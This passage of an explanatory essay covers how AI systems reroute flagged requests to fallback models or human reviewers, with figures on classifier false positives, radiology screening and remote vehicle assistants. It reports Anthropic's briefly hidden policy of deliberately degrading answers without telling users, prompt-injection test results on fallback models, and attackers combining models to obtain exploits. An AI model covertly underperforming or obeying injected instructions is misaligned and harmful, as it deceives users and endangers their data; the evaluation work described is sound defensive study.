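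But suppose 350 of the fallback's 400 errors are on requests that the main model also gets wrong. The fallback then fails on 35% of the requests the main model gets wrong and about 0.6% of the others. Among the rejected requests, it makes about 210 errors on the 600 that the main model gets wrong and about 2 on the other 400.

| | Fallback errs equally often everywhere | Fallback shares the main model's weak spots |
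|---|---|---|
| Fallback's errors on all 10,000 requests | 400 | 400 |
| Fallback's errors on the 1,000 rejected requests | 40 | 212 |
| Main model's errors on the 9,000 accepted requests | 400 | 400 |
| Total errors after rerouting | 440 | 612 |

Rerouting still helps in the second case, cutting total errors from 1,000 to 612. It helps much less than the fallback's average error rate of 4% would suggest, because its error rate on the requests it receives is 21%. A designer who used 4% in the cost rule for choosing a destination would send the fallback many requests that should have gone to a human.

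Models from one company may be especially likely to share weak spots, because they often learn from similar data and feedback. The designer can check for this by running the fallback on a random sample of rejected requests and grading the results. The designer has to repeat the check whenever the threshold changes, because a different threshold rejects different requests.

### How Claude Fable hands over a request

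With its Claude Fable models, Anthropic reroutes possible misuse to a less capable model. Each Fable model has a twin called Mythos, which is the same model with fewer safeguards and is open only to vetted organisations. Fable is available to everyone. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes what happens in its apps:

1. As on Opus 5, classifiers check every request and everything else the model reads, so a web page can trigger a block even when the user's own words are harmless.
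2. If a classifier flags the request, the system stops Fable from answering, even partway through a response.
3. For most categories of request, the system reruns the request on an Opus model in the same conversation.
4. A notice tells the user about the switch, and a label on the response names the model that wrote it.
5. The conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. If the flagged request is still part of the conversation, Fable may be blocked again.

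The destination depends on the category:

| Category | Examples | Current fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | exploits, malware, attack tools | Opus 4.8 |
| Biology and chemistry | virology, toxicology, drug design | Opus 5 |
| Development of frontier language models | infrastructure for distributed training, design of AI chips | Opus 5 |
| Extraction of the model's reasoning | attempts to expose the reasoning behind its summary | none |

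When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it also sent requests that looked like distillation to Opus 4.8. Distillation means training a rival model on another model's outputs. Anthropic now blocks attempts to extract reasoning instead of rerouting them, presumably because a rival could learn from an Opus model's reasoning too.

A user can turn off automatic switching. A blocked request then pauses the conversation, and the user can reword the request or send it to a less capable model.

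Anthropic matches its safeguards to each model's abilities. Opus 5 answers biology questions without a fallback because Anthropic considers it less capable than Fable 5 at the long research tasks that could create significant risk. The newer Opus 5.5 is better at biology, so it has classifiers like Fable 5's and passes dual-use biology requests (those with both beneficial and harmful applications) to Opus 5.

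#### What developers get

Companies that build products on Claude send requests to it through an API. If a request is blocked, the API doesn't pass it to another model by default. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the API returns a normal, successful response that is marked as a refusal and usually includes the category of the flag. Developers who want a fallback model must turn this option on. They can use the model Anthropic recommends for each category or list up to three permitted models themselves.

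The response includes the name of the model that produced it. If a block interrupts an answer that Fable has begun streaming, the fallback model continues from the partial text, so one answer can contain text from both models. For about an hour afterwards, the API may send later requests in that conversation straight to the fallback, which avoids paying for attempts that Fable would predictably decline.

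This arrangement can fail without anyone noticing. Monitoring software that counts only errors will miss refusals, because they arrive as successful responses. If the fallback is overloaded, the user gets the original refusal. An agent that calls other models from inside its tools needs a separate fallback setting for each of those calls. Anthropic advises developers to count refusals and fallback answers separately and to set an alert that triggers if the counts differ.

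### The dispute over hidden safeguards

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it treated requests about developing frontier language models differently from the rest. The model would answer them itself but deliberately give less effective help, without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed this in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, the document that reports its safety tests. The company estimated that the measure would affect roughly 0.03% of traffic (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

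A safeguard that secretly weakens the model's answers is a reject option that hides the rejection. Users who see a refusal know to look elsewhere, but they cannot tell a deliberately weak answer from an ordinary one, so a researcher might abandon a good idea because the model gave poor help with it. Even though the safeguard applies to only a small share of traffic, anyone working in the affected field would have reason to doubt every disappointing answer.

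The policy drew criticism within hours, including from people who usually side with Anthropic on safety. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, objected to losing access for his research "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as a pretext for monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI complained that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same.

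Anthropic reversed the policy by the next day and apologised. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reports the company's explanation. People can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so making it robust enough to release takes time. A hidden safeguard can be narrower, and Anthropic chose one to ship quickly with very few false positives. The company called this "the wrong tradeoff" and said that flagged requests would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8.

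The argument for secrecy has some merit, because an attacker learns from every notice of a switch that the last attempt failed. Anthropic now makes such probing more expensive by charging for some requests that it blocks before any output, namely those about biology, frontier model development and reasoning extraction. It charges only in categories where it measures few false positives, and cybersecurity is not one of them.

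Visibility addresses Lambert's complaint but not Howard's, which was about the restriction itself. Willison also wanted Anthropic to drop the category. The company's developer documentation describes requests in this category as ones that could help build competing models, which its commercial terms restrict. The same system can therefore protect a company's market position as well as the public, and users can only argue about which it is doing if they can see when it is used.

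### Why most flags are false

Anthropic reported at launch that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure doesn't give the share of requests flagged, because longer sessions have more chances to trigger a flag. If every request independently had a 1% chance of being flagged, a session of five requests would have a 4.9% chance of at least one flag, and a session of 100 would have a 63% chance. In practice, flags cluster by subject, so most people may never see one, while a security analyst sees them often.

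Nearly all of these flags can be mistakes even if the classifier is good. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million requests, the results would be:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

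The chance that a flagged request is harmful is

$$\frac{0.0001 \times 0.95}{0.0001 \times 0.95 + 0.9999 \times 0.01} \approx 0.94\%,$$

so about 99% of the flags are false. The classifier is rarely wrong about any one harmless request, but there are 9,999 harmless requests for every harmful one. Cutting the rate of wrong flags by 60%, from 1% to 0.4%, would spare about 6,000 users per million requests, yet almost 98% of the remaining flags would still be false. For half the flags to be right, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless request in 10,500.

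The share of flags that are wrong depends on how common harmful requests are as well as on the classifier. If 1 in 100 requests were harmful, as might be true within a narrow subject, about 51% of the same classifier's flags would be wrong.

#### Moving the boundary in cybersecurity

Anthropic has both tightened and loosened its cyber classifiers. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both models for everyone. The order followed a report from Amazon researchers, who had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

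Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier, introduced when the model returned, that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. According to the document, several weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could find the same vulnerabilities. The classifier therefore diverts these requests to a model that can do much the same work, unless that model's own safeguards block them. Rerouting does little to hinder an attacker using this technique. Its value is the wider safety margin, which makes it harder to get from a borderline request to a dangerous one.

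In a later post, Anthropic divided cybersecurity requests into four groups. Anthropic meant Fable 5's classifiers to block prohibited uses, such as ransomware, and high-risk dual uses, such as penetration testing, in which professionals attack a system to find its weaknesses. The classifiers were meant to allow many low-risk dual uses but block a large fraction of them as a safety margin. They were also meant to allow benign work, such as debugging and responding to a security incident.

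In September Anthropic loosened its rules to let the model search source code for vulnerabilities. The company's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Part of this improvement came from the rule change rather than better detection, because requests that the rules now allow are no longer blocked. Requests for exploit generation, penetration testing or vulnerability scans of compiled programs still go to Opus.

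### Is it better to reroute a flagged request or refuse it?

The large number of false flags is the best argument for rerouting. In the example above, refusing all flagged requests would leave 9,999 harmless users without an answer to stop 95 harmful requests. With rerouting, those users get an answer from a model that was recently the company's best. Anthropic called this "a far better experience than an outright refusal" when it launched Fable 5.

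The evaluation company Vals AI scored Fable 5 in two ways, once with rerouting and once with every refusal counted as a failure. On *GPQA Diamond*, a set of graduate-level science questions, many of which trigger Fable's biology and chemistry classifiers, the score fell from 93.18% with rerouting to 55.56% without it, and the model dropped from second place to 94th. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the two methods gave 75.14% and 74.92% on the company's overall index. Refusals would therefore have made the model much less useful to scientists while barely affecting most users.

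A company can also release a model sooner if wrongly flagging a request does little harm. Anthropic estimates that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed Fable 5's general release by weeks or months. Anthropic could launch the model with a crude classifier because wrongly flagged users still received help from another model.

The 95 harmful requests also get an answer, unless the fallback declines. Let $v$ be the value of a fallback answer to a harmless user, and $h$ the expected harm from a fallback answer to a malicious one. Rerouting beats refusal when

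$$9{,}999\,v > 95\,h, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad h < 105\,v.$$

For most kinds of misuse, a less capable model could meet this condition. If the harm could be a pandemic, $h$ has to be almost zero, so the fallback must either be unable to help meaningfully or refuse the dangerous requests itself. Anthropic relies on both, using Opus models that are weaker and have their own safety systems.

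A weaker model's lower capability protects only against harms that require the stronger model. An older model can easily write a convincing phishing email, so rerouting that request to it gains nothing unless it refuses. Rerouting works best for tasks that only the most capable models can do, such as finding a vulnerability that other models miss.

### The fallback can be the weaker defence

A less capable fallback is usually an older model, and older models can be easier to manipulate. This matters most for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email with hidden instructions to forward the user's private messages. The user is the victim of this attack, although the classifier that diverts the request is meant to guard against malicious users.

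Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports injection tests with the fallback switched on. The security company Gray Swan ran the first test with 1,804 known attacks. The fallback model, Opus 4.8, handled 23% of the runs. It was no weaker than Fable 5.1 on this test, with attacks succeeding in 1 of its 1,653 runs (0.06%), compared with 4 of 5,471 for Fable 5.1 (0.07%).

A second test used an automated attacker that Gray Swan had trained on the test scenarios. It made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios, against models without extra protection from injection. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a blog post that quotes the system card at length, also gives the share of requests that a fallback served.

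| Model requested | Requests served by a fallback | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 99% | 9.70% |
| Fable 5.1 | 95% | 9.26% |
| Opus 5 | 57% | 2.68% |

Fable 5.1 answered 369 of the requests itself, and none of those attacks succeeded. Against a stronger attacker, the fallback model answered 64% of requests, and every successful attack was on one of these. None succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. In a test where the model operated a computer through its screen, 21 of 29 successful attacks were on a fallback model.

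paddo concludes that the safety mechanism is the weakest link in the product. The figures fit that reading, but they don't prove it. The classifiers chose which requests went to Opus 4.8, and the attacks they diverted may have been the more effective ones. Gray Swan also trained its coding attacker against earlier Claude models, so the attacks may have suited Opus 4.8's weaknesses in particular. A cleaner test would run the diverted requests on both models, with the classifiers switched off.

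In the automated tests of behaviour reported in Anthropic's system card, Fable 5.1 with its fallback models was slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the fallback models answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused. Leaving those requests to Mythos 5.1, the stronger model, would have been safer.

An attacker can also combine models. paddo describes a test in which the security firm Trajectory Labs tried to make Fable 5.1 produce a working exploit, sending 6,500 requests over 74 hours. The firm got none from Fable 5.1 alone, but got four with the help of a second, weaker model. Testing each model in isolation would miss this risk.

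Rerouting can still make sense for cybersecurity requests, where the main danger is what a capable model could do for a skilled attacker. But the fallback model needs good defences as well as limited abilities. Separate injection checks cut the success rate of attacks on Fable 5.1 in the coding test from 9.26% to 2.05%.

### Which model gave the answer?

Rerouting makes results harder to reproduce. A score reported for Fable 5 may come from a mixture of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, and Anthropic can change the mixture at any time by adjusting its classifiers. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how evaluators struggled with this in June. Claude Code recorded each switch in a separate log, not in the answer, so the evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work.

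The evaluators scored fallback answers differently. Artificial Analysis found that about 8% of the tasks in its main index went to the fallback, and it published a blended score. Vals AI published one score that included fallback answers and another that counted refusals as failures. *Agents' Last Exam*, a test of long tasks, reported a pass rate of 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on tasks diverted to Opus 4.8. The diverted tasks may have been easier or harder than the rest, so the gap is only a rough measure of what users lost.

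Both kinds of score are useful. A blended score describes what a customer receives, while a score for the underlying model is closer to what an attacker could get by evading the classifiers. An evaluator can report both only if the system records every switch. The UK AI Security Institute's *Fallbacks* explains that Inspect, the institute's testing software, can retry a declined request on another Claude model and records which model served each answer. ChatGPT names the active model when asked, which would be much less useful here because an evaluator would have to ask after every message.

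#### What legitimate users lose

Rerouting can harm security professionals the most, because their ordinary work resembles an attack. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told CSO that Fable 5 had sent his routine incident response and forensic tasks to Opus 4.8. Anthropic later listed incident response among the benign uses its classifiers should allow, so by the company's definition at least some of these switches were errors.

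Cyber safeguards can also worsen results for people outside security. On *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, a test of agents on technical work such as physics simulation and formal proofs, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. They are the same model, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so chance could account for some of the difference. According to paddo, the test contains no cybersecurity tasks, which would make all of those interventions false positives.

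In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, said that users wanted to depend less on Claude partly because of the interventions. If these users move to a provider with weaker safeguards, the false positives will have reduced safety as well as convenience.

Even better classifiers can't always separate legitimate requests from harmful ones, because a penetration tester and a criminal may type the same words. Anthropic also checks who is asking. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for Mythos 5.2, while everyone else gets Fable 5.2 with strong safeguards in both fields. Vetting provides information that the request doesn't contain, but it doesn't help students or independent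 researchers who have no organisation to apply through.

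## Does sending the case to a human catch the error?

A fallback model may fail on the same requests as the main model. Human reviewers usually fail on different ones, so escalating to them can help with cases that no model handles reliably. But escalation prevents an error only if a reviewer gets to the case in time and decides it correctly.

Suppose a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases. The rejector escalates 150 cases, including 70 of the errors. Perfect reviewers would correct all 70 and leave 30. If the reviewers instead correct 80% of the 70 errors and wrongly change 5% of the 80 correct answers, they remove 56 errors and add 4, which leaves 48. The net reduction is 52 errors, about a quarter less than the 70 that perfect reviewers would remove.

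### When is a review worth its price?

Content moderators constantly have to decide whether to trust a language model's verdict on a post or pay a person to check it, because there are too many posts for people to read. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained a rejector to make this decision.

The model answers each moderation question with a single digit: 0 for no, 1 for yes, 2 if the evidence is inconclusive and 3 if the policy's definition is. The rejector then uses several signals:

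- the probabilities of the possible digits, including the gap between the top two
- the model's stated confidence, as a number from 0 to 100 and as one of five bands
- whether the model answered 2 or 3

A ridge regression combines these signals into an estimate of the chance that the model is right. Ridge regression is a linear method that keeps its weights small, which helps when several signals carry nearly the same information. Bachar and colleagues also tried signals from step-by-step reasoning but left them out because reasoning inflated the model's confidence and worsened its calibration.

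The digits 2 and 3 also suggest different remedies. If the evidence is unclear, a senior reviewer can look at the post. If the policy is unclear, the company needs to fix its guidelines, or reviewers will keep receiving the same kind of case.

#### The cost formula

Let $L$ be the cost of an error that nobody catches and $k$ the cost of a review. Bachar and colleagues estimated $L$ from the customers a company would lose and $k$ from reviewers' hourly pay, and set $k$ at about 0.64 of $L$. They compute the cost of a policy as

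$$C = L \cdot W_t + (k - L) \cdot W_e + k \cdot R_e,$$

where $W_t$ is the number of wrong answers the system trusts, $W_e$ the number of wrong answers it escalates, and $R_e$ the number of right answers it escalates.

The first dataset contains 1,680 English texts that people labelled for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. The table shows the results for GPT-4o mini on about 900 test cases. The last column, recalculated from the published figures, counts only a loss of $L$ for each missed error and $k$ for each review.

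| Policy | Escalations | Published cost | Recalculated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust every answer | 0 | $127 | $127 |
| Best simple confidence score | 331 | $132 | about $229 |
| Trained rejector | 148 | $38 | about $127 |

In the published figures, the trained rejector cuts the cost from $132 to $38. Using the simple score to escalate cases costs more than never escalating, because it sends so many correct answers to reviewers.

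The published formula understates the cost of escalation because it counts the saving from each caught error twice. An error that a reviewer catches no longer appears in $W_t$, which already saves the company $L$, but the second term subtracts $L$ again. The $127 for trusting every answer does not include this extra subtraction, so it is not comparable with the other two figures.

In the recalculation, the trained rejector only breaks even. A review costs 64% as much as an error, so it is worthwhile only if more than 64% of the reviewed answers are wrong. The recalculated share is almost exactly 64%, or about 95 of the 148 escalated answers.

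The trained rejector is still far better than the simple score because it finds nearly as many errors (about 95 compared with 103) with fewer than half the reviews. If errors were more expensive, say ten times the cost of a review, escalation would cut the total cost by about 60% with the trained rejector and by about half with the simple score.

An extended version of *LLM Performance Predictors* reports how the total cost changes with the price of a review, but the figures look unreliable. For GPT-4o mini on the text dataset, the total cost falls from 78 to 38 and then rises to 178 as reviews become more expensive. The threshold stays the same throughout, so a higher price per review cannot lower the total cost.

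#### Mixed results on video

The second dataset has 1,500 short videos in 12 languages. For GPT-4o mini, the published cost was $42 with no escalation, $37 with the best simple score, and $22 with the trained rejector. The trained rejector beat every simple score for six of the nine models tested. For two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-32B, it cost more than no escalation, even with the generous formula.

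These figures assume that every review costs the same and that reviewers correct every error they receive. If they corrected only 80% of the errors, a review would be worth its cost only when at least 80% of the escalated answers were wrong. Bachar and colleagues acknowledge that real costs vary with the severity of the error and the reviewer's expertise. Their rejector predicts only the model's errors, whereas learning to defer would also account for which cases the reviewers handle well.

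### How AI can direct radiologists' attention

Breast screening provides better evidence because researchers have measured what the humans did. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram independently. Most mammograms show no cancer, so AI can help decide which ones need more attention.

Two large studies tested this in different ways. In Sweden, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. The AI system scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and, if it was 8 or higher, marks on suspicious areas.

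*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the German study, PRAIM, in which two radiologists still read every examination. The AI software tagged more than half of the examinations as normal. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist judged one of these to be normal, the software alerted them and showed where to look again.

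| | Swedish trial | German study |
|---|---|---|
| Design | randomized | observational |
| Women | 105,934 | 461,818 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, with and without AI | 6.4 and 5.0 | 6.7 and 5.7 |
| Women recalled for more tests per 1,000, with and without AI | 20.9 and 19.4 | 37.4 and 38.3 |
| Radiologists' readings | 44% fewer | two per examination, as before |

#### What explains the Swedish results?

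*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group. False alarms were almost equally common in the two groups. Radiologists made 61,248 readings with AI and 109,692 without it.

In a later analysis, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) found that 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women were diagnosed between screening rounds among those screened with AI, and 1.76 among those screened without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial ruled out an increase of 20% or more, which was its main aim. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer got a correct negative result.

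The saving in work comes from triage, which uses the score to decide how many radiologists read an examination. Radiologists probably found the extra cancers because the scores and marks drew their attention to them, not because of triage, which only takes second readers away. Sorting may have helped too, if radiologists looked harder at examinations the system put in the highest group. The trial tested triage and the display of findings together, so it can't separate their effects. Adding a third group, with triage but no visible scores or marks, could have separated them.

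#### What explains the German results?

In the German study, the safety net accounts for much of the gain in cancer detection. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and changed their minds after 1,077 of them. This led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or about 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, compared with an estimated total gain of 1.0 per 1,000. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have gone undetected, although the other radiologist might have caught some of them. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were for cancers.

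The effect of the "normal" tag is harder to measure. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on tagged examinations and 67 seconds on the rest. But normal examinations are easier to read anyway, and the study couldn't record reading times without AI.

The study is also open to bias because radiologists chose when to use the AI software. They could see the "normal" tags before choosing, and some used the software for the tagged examinations but not for the rest. This left more suspicious cases in the control group. Before adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000. The larger difference in the table comes from a statistical adjustment that gives more weight to comparable examinations. Eisemann and colleagues tested the adjustment in several ways and got similar results, but a randomized trial would not need this adjustment.

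Some of the additional cancers may not have needed treatment. In the German study, detection of ductal carcinoma in situ rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women. This early form has not spread into surrounding tissue, and some cases would never become dangerous. The Swedish trial also found more in situ cancers, but most of its increase was in invasive cancers.

#### Could the AI clear mammograms by itself?

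In both studies, at least one person looked at every image. Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal. Compared with standard reading, the workload would have fallen by 56.7% and recalls by 15.0%, and the detection rate would have been 16.7% higher. The detection rate was 17.6% higher when radiologists read every examination.

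In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations that the software tagged as normal, or about one in 7,700. Those cancers would have been missed if no radiologist had read these examinations. The count excludes cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed, which show up only in later years.

### Why reviewers miss errors

The German software shows its alert only after the radiologist has made a judgment. The delay is meant to limit automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly.

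The effect can be very large. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each one, and the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
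| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the ratings right after a wrong suggestion.

This matters more for escalated cases because the model is wrong about them more often. Suppose the model is right on 90% of all cases but on only half of those it escalates. If the very experienced radiologists saw its suggestions and behaved as they did in the experiment, they would be right on about 79% of all cases and 64% of escalated ones. The inexperienced group would be right on only half of the escalated cases.

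#### Should the reviewer see the model's answer?

One solution is to hide the AI system's prediction from the person reviewing the case. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2022) tested this with wildlife camera photographs that an AI system had deferred to people. The people did best when they knew that the system had deferred but did not see its prediction. The deferral may have signalled that the image was difficult without suggesting an answer.

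*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, a retrospective analysis that preceded the German study, used a similar design. The software referred both suspicious and uncertain examinations to a radiologist without indicating how it had classified them. But the analysis used decisions that radiologists had already made without AI, so it could not measure whether they would read an examination differently if they knew the software had referred it.

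The Swedish results suggest that radiologists find fewer cancers when the AI's answer is hidden. As a compromise, the German software lets the radiologist decide first and then shows any disagreement. This takes longer, with a median reading time of 99 seconds for examinations with an alert, compared with 16 seconds for those tagged as normal.

The wording of the question can also matter. In January 2026 a self-driving Waymo car in Austin stopped near a school bus and sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" According to preliminary findings from the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the worker replied "No". The car then drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. There was no crash, and five other vehicles also passed the bus. But the car had already stopped before it sent the question, so the escalation made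 the outcome worse.

Remote workers only advise the car, and this is supposed to provide a second layer of protection. Senator Markey's office (2026) asked seven companies about this, and all claimed their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. The office says the school bus case casts doubt on this claim.

#### Loss of practice

Reviewers can also lose skills they no longer use. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In examinations carried out without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI was introduced and 22.4% in the three months after.

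The study was observational, so differences between the patients may explain part of the drop. If the effect is real, it is a particular problem for escalation, because a reject option gives the easy cases to the machine and relies on people to handle the hard ones well. Those people may then see too few ordinary cases to stay in practice.

#### Rare errors in a long queue

People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, half of which had cancer, they missed 12%.

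A good rejector therefore helps reviewers by raising the share of errors in their queue. In the moderation study, about 15% of all text test cases were errors, compared with roughly 64% of those the trained rejector escalated.

Misuse is much rarer, so reviewers would have a harder task. In the earlier example of a misuse classifier, only 95 of the 10,094 flagged requests were harmful, so a reviewer would read more than 100, on average, to find one. If reviewers missed 30% of the harmful requests, as the radiologists did in routine work, about 28 of the 95 would get through. Reading text differs from searching an image, so the miss rate could be higher or lower. An operator can measure it by adding requests with known answers to the queue, much as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms.

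### What happens when the queue fills up?

Even excellent reviewers can handle only so many cases. Suppose a system receives 1,000 requests an hour, and its reviewers can together finish 100 reviews an hour. In the simplest queueing model, requests arrive at random, review times vary, and the team works like one very fast reviewer. If $\lambda$ is the number of escalations per hour and $\mu$ is the number of reviews the team can finish, the average time from escalation to decision is

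$$\frac{1}{\mu - \lambda} \text{ hours}.$$

| Share of requests escalated | Escalations per hour | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 80 | 3 minutes |
| 9% | 90 | 6 minutes |
| 9.5% | 95 | 12 minutes |
| 9.9% | 99 | 1 hour |
| 11% | 110 | keeps growing |

Raising the escalation rate from 9% to 9.9% makes the average wait ten times as long. At 11%, the team falls behind by ten cases every hour. After an eight-hour shift, about 80 cases are waiting, and a new case waits about 48 minutes for a reviewer.

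Escalated cases are harder than average, so a manager who plans with the average review time for all cases will hire too few reviewers. Reviewers under pressure may also hurry and miss more errors just when more cases need attention.

The designer has to decide in advance what the system does when no reviewer is free. If the system uses its own answer after a time limit, the safety layer stops working when the most cases need review. If it waits, the user gets no answer in the meantime, which is dangerous in some settings. Another option is to escalate only the 90 riskiest cases each hour, whatever their scores. This keeps the queue short, but in an hour with many risky cases the system will answer some that it would normally escalate.

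#### The San Francisco power cut

The calculation assumes that requests arrive independently, but they don't always. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off traffic lights across the city, so many of Waymo's driverless cars needed help at once.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's account. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, and the requests came in a "concentrated spike". This created a backlog, and some of the delayed replies added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. Waymo paused the service in the area and had its cars pull over, then returned them to their depots in waves.

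The account fits the queueing model. A confirmation step that works for one broken light can overwhelm reviewers when hundreds break together. Waymo introduced the step as a precaution in its early deployment and says it worked during smaller outages. The figure of 7,000 is the number of junctions crossed. The company does not say how many cars asked for help, how long they waited or how many workers were on duty, so outsiders cannot tell how far demand exceeded capacity.

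Later figures give a rough idea of the spare capacity. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote workers on duty worldwide in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. If every car were on the road, each could use an average of 1.4 minutes of a worker's time per hour. If 500 cars in one city each asked a question every five minutes, and each question took a minute to answer, they would keep 100 workers continuously busy, more than Waymo had on duty worldwide.

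It is unknown how close the company normally is to this limit. None of the seven companies that Markey questioned disclosed how often its remote workers step in, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

Some of the delayed robotaxis were also blocking others, according to a comment published by Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology. Answering requests one at a time may not clear such a jam, because one car may have to move before another can. Adding workers would shorten the queue of requests but wouldn't by itself solve this problem.

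Waymo has responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". In effect, it has lowered the threshold for acting without a human in this situation. This is sensible if the cars were usually right and confirmation from remote workers added little, but Waymo has not published how often those workers overruled a car.

### Testing the agent and its reviewers as one system

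A test of the model alone can't show how much human work a company will need. *READY or Not*, published by Scale AI in September 2026, evaluates an AI agent together with its reviewers. The company chooses a target, such as 76% of cases completed correctly, and the READY method then searches for the cheapest rule for human review that meets it.

The case study used 750 audits of patient records. In one type of audit, the agent had to decide whether a patient in intensive care had developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It gave a verdict and stated its confidence, and the system sent verdicts below a threshold to a clinician. If the system accepts a share $c$ of the cases, the agent is right on a share $a$ of those, and reviewers are right on a share $h$ of the rest, the share of correct results is

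$$R = c\,a + (1 - c)\,h.$$

The researchers chose the threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. An agent qualified only if the lower 95% confidence bound on $R$ was above the target. To allow for luck in the first half, they chose thresholds that exceeded the target by 5 percentage points on those cases. Across a range of targets, 95% of the thresholds chosen this way passed the test on the other half, compared with 46% without the margin.

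The table shows five of the 16 agents at a target of 76%.

| Agent | Accuracy alone | Cases sent to review | Qualified | Reviewer accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 21.3% | yes | 66.1% |
| Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | yes | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | yes | 80.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | no | none is enough |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | only with full review | 76.0% |

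Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 are almost equally accurate on their own, but GPT-5.4 needs about a third more human reviews. Its stated confidence is worse at separating right verdicts from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.60 compared with 0.68 for Sonnet 5. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence values, which left so few thresholds that the method had to send every case to a clinician.

GLM-5.2 sent the fewest cases to review and still reached an estimated 76.2%. It failed because its margin over the target was too small to rule out chance. Better reviewers wouldn't have changed this because they saw so few of the cases.

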